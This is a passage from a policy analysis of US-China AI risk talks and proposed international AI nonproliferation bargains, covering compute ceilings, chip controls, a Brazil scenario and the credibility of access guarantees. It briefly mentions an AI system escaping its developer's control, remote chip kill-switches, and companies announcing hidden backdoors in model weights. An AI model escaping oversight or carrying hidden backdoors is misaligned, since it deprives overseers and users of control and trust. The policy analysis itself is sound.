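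Applying this to AI would be harder for China than the principle suggests. Bessent wanted to make sure non-state actors did not "get ahold of" the models. Taken literally, that aim rules out publishing the weights of any model powerful enough to worry about, which would affect Chinese companies more than American ones. The two governments seem to have considered the problem. Before the September talks, Bessent said he expected them to cover both open and closed models, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. Neither government has published what they said about open models.

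A rule against non-state actors could also limit states. If a French company published a model that helped criminals break into Chinese banks, Beijing might ask Paris to stop the next release. That would restrict what French developers could do with their models, but they could still train them. China could defend the request at the United Nations if it held the Chinese developer Moonshot to the same standard. A ban on French frontier training would be harder to defend, and neither government has publicly reported discussing one.

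### Two leading powers, or first and second?

American officials have described the United States and China as the two leading AI powers. After the New York talks, Bessent said he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", as Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. In May, Trump had said that other nations were in the AI race "but mostly it is the two of us".

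Beijing accepts about half of this. Guo called the countries "two leading AI powers" in Xinhua's English version, which Geopolitechs translates as "two major AI powers". In September Xi said that both had "strong AI capabilities" and should draw on each other's strengths. These phrases put China in the same class as the United States without ranking it second. They also leave open the possibility that other countries are leading AI powers.

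Guo concluded from the phrase that the two countries, as leading powers, needed to work together so that AI would serve the "common welfare of the international community". That gives them an extra responsibility but no extra right. In its statements on these talks, China does not claim a special status in AI like the one it has under the nuclear treaty.

Guo's sentence is also the closest Beijing has come to explaining the talks to other countries. It does not seem to have given WAICO's members a separate explanation. Geopolitechs notes that in its general diplomacy, Beijing still wants the United Nations to play the central role and objects to rules driven by a small group of countries. The bilateral talks are compatible with that position as long as the two governments only exchange information. They would start to conflict with it if Chinese and American officials agreed on a threshold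 for dangerous models and then brought it to the UN for approval.

Chinese state media and commentators have presented the talks as a sign of Chinese strength, according to Asia Times. They said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai in July. However, China and the United States had agreed in May to hold a dialogue, two months before the Shanghai conference.

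Those members have a practical reason to care about the channel. Many of them use Chinese models, and an accident involving one could affect a hospital in Nairobi as easily as a bank in New York. Under the September terms, China would have to warn only Washington. It could pass similar warnings to its partners, through WAICO or directly, and its willingness to do so would be better evidence of its commitment to equal treatment than another speech.

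### Managing a rivalry, or the start of joint control?

Most experts see the talks as a way for two rivals to reduce accidents. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises. Sun said it would work without strategic trust because both sides have the same weaknesses. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at a Singapore research institute, called the channel an easily achievable confidence-building measure. He expected it to have little effect on the competition and noted that the arrangement did not include AI companies.

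Some American proposals would deliberately keep the talks that modest. Brookings, a Washington research institute, recommends that technical experts from both countries meet regularly without trading concessions. It would postpone "red lines" and limits on releases until the two sides had rebuilt some trust, and handle export controls and international regulation separately. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that even an exchange could lack substance. It argues that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies in both countries can test models, set thresholds and act on what they learn.

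There is still some reason to think the arrangement could grow into joint control. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends keeping the channel bilateral because the two countries lead in frontier AI and a small group is easier to coordinate. The same reasoning would favour keeping the number of frontier states small. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Sedensky that the mechanism sets a precedent other countries may follow. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Four years later, while still rivals, they submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would bar countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them.

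But by 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted such a treaty, and there is no comparable sign of agreement between the United States and China on AI. Two days before Xi's visit to the White House, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Each country is also gathering its own partners. In June the Trump administration discussed an American-led effort to coordinate AI standards at the G7, a group of rich democracies, and in July China founded WAICO.

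On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said the same week that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. To control new entrants together, the two governments would need a common policy on chips, but they have not yet publicly agreed even to discuss China's own access.

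The public record cannot rule out a private understanding. Officials may have discussed South Korea's or the Emirates' AI ambitions and left them out of the readouts. Beijing would have a strong reason to omit them, given what it tells other governments about monopolies. Chinese readouts are also often vague, so their omission of the non-state protocol and the military pledge does not prove that Bessent made either up. Joint action would be easier to detect than a joint intention, but there are no reports so far that Beijing and Washington have begun to refuse the same customers or have pressed the same third government to hold back a model.

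## What kind of nonproliferation bargain could China accept?

China could most easily accept an agreement that keeps dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists but leaves every state free to train its own models. It might also accept one in which other states give up frontier training, provided those states get reliable access and a vote, and the states that continue training accept limits too. A deal that simply reserved frontier AI for China and the United States would contradict Chinese diplomacy the most, and it would suit Chinese interests less than it seems to.

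### What the proposals would require

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI) want to keep advanced AI from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. Their proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) would require little of ordinary states. Superpowers would keep building advanced AI, but any that seemed to be seeking a monopoly would have to expect sabotage from a rival. Sellers of high-end chips would need a licence naming the buyer, and officials would check that the chips stayed where they belonged. The chips could also report their location and shut down unless an authority kept renewing their permission to run. Governments would agree to prevent anyone from publishing the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

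*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, proposes a worldwide ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. That is about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. People could keep using larger models that already exist, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre. AI Singapore's adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen took roughly 2 × 10^22 operations, so it would have needed both inspectors' approval.

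The United States and China would also run the agreement. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto, and could amend the text without a vote of the other member countries. Those countries could only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. Countries that stayed out would get no AI chips from members. If sanctions failed, members could use cyberattacks or military force to stop a dangerous project.

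Other proposals centre on chips or a shared project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that an international agency had found compliant with safety rules. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single multinational project that would develop advanced AI and share the gains among its members. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of a universal limit on compute, with principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

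*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds that security agreements often attract members by offering them clear benefits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses offering AI resources to states behind the frontier, and cites work by Claire Dennis and colleagues suggesting that frontier states might want to share them because doing so could enlarge their markets. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) supports helping countries pay for the infrastructure that AI runs on.

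The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) is a partly Chinese counterpart. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, and the contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. The paper shows what Chinese experts and companies were willing to endorse publicly, though it is not government policy. It calls for a system centred on the United Nations that protects every country's equal right to develop and use AI. It also proposes international rules for computing power, data and open-source algorithms, and an emergency mechanism that could suspend hazardous research. Duties would depend on each country's capacity, so leading developers would have to assess the risks of frontier models. The people and countries affected could supervise them.

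| Proposal | Who forgoes what | Who keeps frontier AI | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Terrorists and small pariah states: top chips and dangerous models. Everyone: publishing expert-virologist models | The superpowers, and other states that can build it | National export officials; between superpowers, the threat of sabotage |
| Scher and colleagues | Everyone: training above 10^24 operations, and some research | Nobody trains it; owners keep existing models | The United States and China, with a technical body |
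| Secure Chips Agreement | States that have not passed an agency's checks: large numbers of top chips | States that pass and can build it | Member states that export chips |
| MAGIC | National projects: advanced AI development | One multinational project | Member states |
| World Internet Conference | Anyone running hazardous research: that research, in an emergency | No recognised holders | A UN-centred system, partly through countries' reputations |

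### Testing four designs on China

One possible bargain would let the United States and China keep frontier AI while every other state forgoes it. This would give China much the same status as it has under the nuclear treaty. There is also a practical case for starting with these two countries. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could build a restraint regime around a US-China agreement, with each country bringing in its allies, and warns that if AI developers spread more widely, there would be more actors to satisfy. But a bargain that reserved frontier AI for two countries would be the kind of technological monopoly that Chinese officials condemn.

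Beijing would presumably ask for the best American chips in return for helping to stop South Korea or France from training frontier models. A bargain built on the Secure Chips Agreement could be worse for China, which might have to pass an inspection before buying chips from the United States and its allies.

A single ceiling for all states, including those that already have advanced AI, fits China's stated position much better because no state would have a right that another lacked. The chemical weapons treaty works this way, and China has accepted its intrusive inspections. But in the version proposed by Scher and colleagues, the same limit would apply to everyone, while a council of two governments, one of them China, would approve all other countries' larger training runs. Beijing might like having that seat, but it would have trouble justifying the arrangement to countries without one,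 such as Brazil.

The effect on China's interests is hard to predict. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback of their plan, and a low ceiling would make America's extra chips less useful. Chinese developers are also good at getting results from limited compute. However, anyone who had a large model when the agreement was signed could keep running it, and the best ones would be American. China can now hope to close a gap of some months, but the ban would preserve that gap for as long as it lasted. China would also have to stop training new flagship models and accept American inspectors in its data centres. Both council members would have to agree to each surprise inspection, so China could at least refuse one, though the United States could do the same.

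A time limit would help, because China could more easily accept being behind for five years than indefinitely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. However, developers might use the last year to prepare for a race.

China could most easily accept limits that apply only to non-state actors and listed dangerous capabilities, because the right it claims belongs to countries. The list would also be familiar to China, since the ministries' October draft already names malicious code. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would guard its chips for the same reason that Russia and the United States both want Russia's nuclear material secured.

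China would have more difficulty with Hendrycks and colleagues' phrase "small pariah states". Iran, Cuba, Venezuela and Belarus, all under US sanctions, have signed WAICO's founding agreement. China would probably accept only targets named by the UN Security Council, where it has a veto. It would also notice that in their example of chip smuggling, the chips go through Singapore to China. Beijing has good reason to help keep chips from terrorists, but not to help track chips its own companies want.

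The rule on publishing weights would hurt China more than the United States, because the best open models are Chinese. China might still accept a narrow rule, since a company could remove material on viruses from its training data, as Moonshot did with material on cyberattacks.

The remaining design is a trade in which states give up training AI above a threshold in return for guaranteed access and a vote. It meets China's demands to use AI and to have a voice in governing it, and part of its demand to develop AI. It meets the demand for equality only if the states that hold frontier AI accept duties that the others do not have.

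Whether China would dislike the vote depends on the majority required. Under a two-thirds rule, the countries that vote against China's UN resolutions on access to technology could not outvote it. But some of China's usual supporters might well back a proposal to limit both holders.

| Design | Fit with China's principles | Fit with China's interests | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two holders keep frontier AI; others forgo it | Poor: creates a monopoly | Mixed: status and fewer rivals, but fewer friends and perhaps permanent second place | No, at least in public |
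| One ceiling for everyone | Good on the limit; poor if two states run it | Mixed: makes US chips less useful, but stops China's new flagship models | Not now; perhaps after a disaster |
| Limits only on non-state actors and listed dangers | Very good, if the UN names any state targets | Good, except for the limits on open weights | Yes, if the list is short |
| A threshold in return for access and a vote | Fair: satisfies use and voice, but not equality | Fair: influence as a supplier, but China is short of chips to supply | Possibly, if the holders accept duties too |

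All of this assumes that governments want an agreement, and few have shown that they do. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, argues that major changes in global institutions need a crisis, and that when the UN discussed AI in 2024 there was no will to create an ambitious institution and no money for one. The kind of crisis would probably affect which agreement governments sought. After a large cyberattack by criminals using an open model, they would turn to a list of dangerous capabilities. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, they would find it easier to imagine a ceiling for everyone.

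### Brazil stays below 10^26

Suppose the holders ask Brazil never to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. In return it gets service access to the best American and Chinese models, and 5,000 H100s for a national data centre. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would reach the ceiling after

10^26 ÷ (5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 5 × 10^7 seconds

or about 19 months. An inspector could check compliance fairly easily by making sure that no single job ran for more than a year and that nobody had linked the chips to a larger cluster.

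Brazil could do a lot below that ceiling. Adapting a model on the scale of AI Singapore's work would take about three hours, and training a 32-billion-parameter model from scratch, like the larger dense version of Qwen3, would take about 40 days. Few countries would have to give up a project already under way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) places even France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below the frontier on estimated compute. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a forecast that training a prominent model will cost $1 billion by 2027, more than most research institutions anywhere could pay.

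The deal treats the words of China's claim quite differently:

| Words of the 2023 claim | What the deal does to them |
|---|---|
| "All countries" | Breaks them, because the ceiling applies only to countries that are not holders |
| Whatever their "size, strength or social system" | Breaks them on strength: a country's AI strength at signature decides whether it faces the ceiling |
| "Equal rights" | Breaks them: a Chinese company may start a training run that a Brazilian one may not |
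| "To develop" | Satisfies them for local models, data centres and applications, but not for the largest training runs |
| "And use AI" | Satisfies them if Brazil gets the same models as the holders' own citizens, at the same time |

In China's claim of an equal right to develop AI, "equal" is a bigger obstacle to a bargain than "develop." The Chinese verb for "develop" is broad enough to cover almost everything Brazil would still be doing under the bargain, but the claim contains no justification for exempting China from the limits on Brazil.

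Beijing could present the deal as Brazil's sovereign choice of AI that suits its "national conditions", a phrase from the 2025 Action Plan. It could also borrow the idea of differentiated responsibility from the World Internet Conference. China would then describe training above the line as a burden, because countries that do it must accept outside testing, report accidents and share the results. Brazil would be excused from that burden. This would be believable if China accepted those duties itself. If it didn't, a Brazilian journalist could ask why China had not given up such training too.

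The ceiling would also cause trouble later. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in two years Brazil could do with 10^26 operations what would take 9 × 10^26 today. The holders might then want to cut the ceiling to about 10^25, and Brazil would object that it had agreed to a higher one. A vote on changing the ceiling would matter more to Brazil than a vote on most other issues.

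### What the claim does in a negotiation

If every country has a right to develop AI, Brazil gives up a right when it promises to stay below the ceiling, and can ask for more in return than it otherwise could. But how much a country can ask for depends mostly on what it could actually do. South Korea can ask for a lot because it could train a frontier model, whatever China says about rights, while Lesotho can ask for very little. Small countries could still bargain together over their signatures, because the countries that keep frontier AI would want many signatories to make the agreement look legitimate.

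If other countries demanded more in a nonproliferation bargain, China would not have to supply most of the extra hardware. If 30 countries each received as many chips as Brazil, the total would be 150,000 H100s. China is too short of AI chips to spare many, so the United States would probably supply most of them, while China would provide open models and training courses. Beijing could therefore encourage other countries to ask for more while giving up fairly little itself, although Washington would see this too and might ask China to contribute in some other way.

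Countries that refuse to sign could also use China's claim to defend their refusal. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues, without relying on that claim, that compute thresholds become a barrier to local innovation and force countries in the Global South to depend on services from the North. An Indian or French minister could add that China's own initiative promises every country the right to develop AI. China's best reply would be that nobody has to sign and that a state may choose not to exercise a right. That reply works only if countries can refuse without penalty. If the holders cut off chips to countries that refuse, as Scher and colleagues would, China would be helping to obstruct another country's AI development.

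China could instead use its record to act as a broker. For years it has asked at the UN for wider access to AI, and its models already run in many of the countries whose consent it would seek. China would have an interest in the result because it would keep its own frontier model, but this need not disqualify it, since negotiators often trust a country to speak for its friends without thinking it neutral. A more serious limit is that the countries most able to build frontier AI are mostly America's friends. China might bring in Brazil, Indonesia and perhaps Russia, but Washington would have to persuade South Korea, Japan and France.

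Finally, China could use the claim as an excuse to stay out. It might say it cannot sign an unequal treaty when its real worry is that the terms would freeze it in second place. The United States could test this by offering the same ceiling for both countries, with every state represented in the body that runs it. If China still refused, inequality would not have been its main objection. Washington is unlikely to make that offer while President Trump rejects any global mechanism to control AI, so for now China does not need an excuse. China also objected to the nuclear treaty, but it eventually joined.

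### Would anyone believe the promise of access?

Brazil would keep its side of the bargain each year by not building a larger cluster. Its engineers would take other jobs, and any plans for such a cluster would go out of date. After five years, the holders would have less reason to keep their side because Brazil would be less able to abandon its own. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a sincere promise may later stop being worth keeping.

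The American order that cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows that the worry is realistic, and Beijing could also tighten its export rules. Finke assumes that powerful states in an AI agreement would face few material constraints and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The World Internet Conference also relies on reputation, and would regularly assess each country's participation to discourage "arbitrary withdrawal". States do care about their reputations, but that did not prevent the June order.

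A rough calculation shows how much the fallback matters. Suppose service access is worth 10 points a year to Brazil, and a weaker programme of its own would be worth 6. If the supplier cuts off access, Brazil needs three years to arrange a replacement. Let *U* be the average number of years access lasts before a cut-off, and *F* the yearly value of whatever Brazil can still use during a cut-off.

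Average yearly value = (10*U* + 3*F*) ÷ (*U* + 3)

If Brazil has nothing to fall back on, *F* is 0, and accepting the deal beats the national programme only if access lasts more than four and a half years on average. If Brazil has downloaded models and its own chips, *F* is 5, and the threshold falls to nine months. The points are invented, but the comparison suggests that Brazil should care more about the models and chips it has on its own soil than about the strength of any promise not to cut it off.

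The most believable guarantee is therefore something the holders have already handed over. China has an advantage because its companies publish their models' weights, but weights go out of date quickly, so China would have to promise new ones every few months. Some companies now keep their best models private, and Beijing would have to forbid this or pay them to publish. The American equivalent is chips, which last several years and which China could not match in number.

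Some of the tools for policing the agreement would undermine these guarantees. Hendrycks and colleagues want chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their permission, and Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify what they were doing. Brazil could then lose the use of its 5,000 chips almost as easily as it could lose a subscription. A compromise would be to let the chips run by default and require several parties, including one that Brazil trusted, to agree before anyone could switch them off. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that companies could deter thieves by announcing that their weights contain hidden backdoors, but this would also alarm governments that had received the weights legally.

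Nuclear trade offers another precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough for one large reactor, which it can sell to a country whose supplier has cut it off for political reasons. An AI reserve could hold the weights of recent American and Chinese models in a neutral country and release them to a member that lost access without breaking the rules. The two countries would have to replace the weights often and accept that intelligence services would target the site. They would probably agree to store only models somewhat behind their best.

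The agreement could also release Brazil from its pledge if its access stopped, but this would help only if Brazil could make use of its release. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long, but Brazil would need much longer to assemble the chips and engineers. Scher and colleagues propose that a departing member give 12 months' notice, surrender its large chip clusters or see them destroyed, and remain open to attack if it trained a dangerous model. Those terms would stop Brazil from joining to get chips and then leaving with them, but they would also prevent it from punishing a holder for breaking its promise.

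Neither holder can easily convince others by its word alone. The United States could pass a law requiring officials to give notice and show a specific danger before cutting off a member, which a president would find harder to reverse than a department's letter. China could write its exemption for APIs into the agreement and automatically license installations on members' own servers, but few outsiders would expect a Chinese court to overrule the ministries. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to trample other countries, lists several unsolved technical problems in proving such claims about an AI system. It also warns that if the United States could make binding promises, adversaries might find it easier to coerce it into making more of them.

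Having two suppliers may protect Brazil better than either government's promise. If the United States or China cut off access to its models, Brazil could turn to the other country's. Each would also have a commercial reason to behave better than its rival. But a nonproliferation bargain would require the two to cooperate against countries that broke the rules, and the better they cooperated, the less Brazil could count on one to help when the other cut it off. The agreement would therefore need to bar each from joining the other's cut-off unless the members had voted that Brazil broke its pledge.
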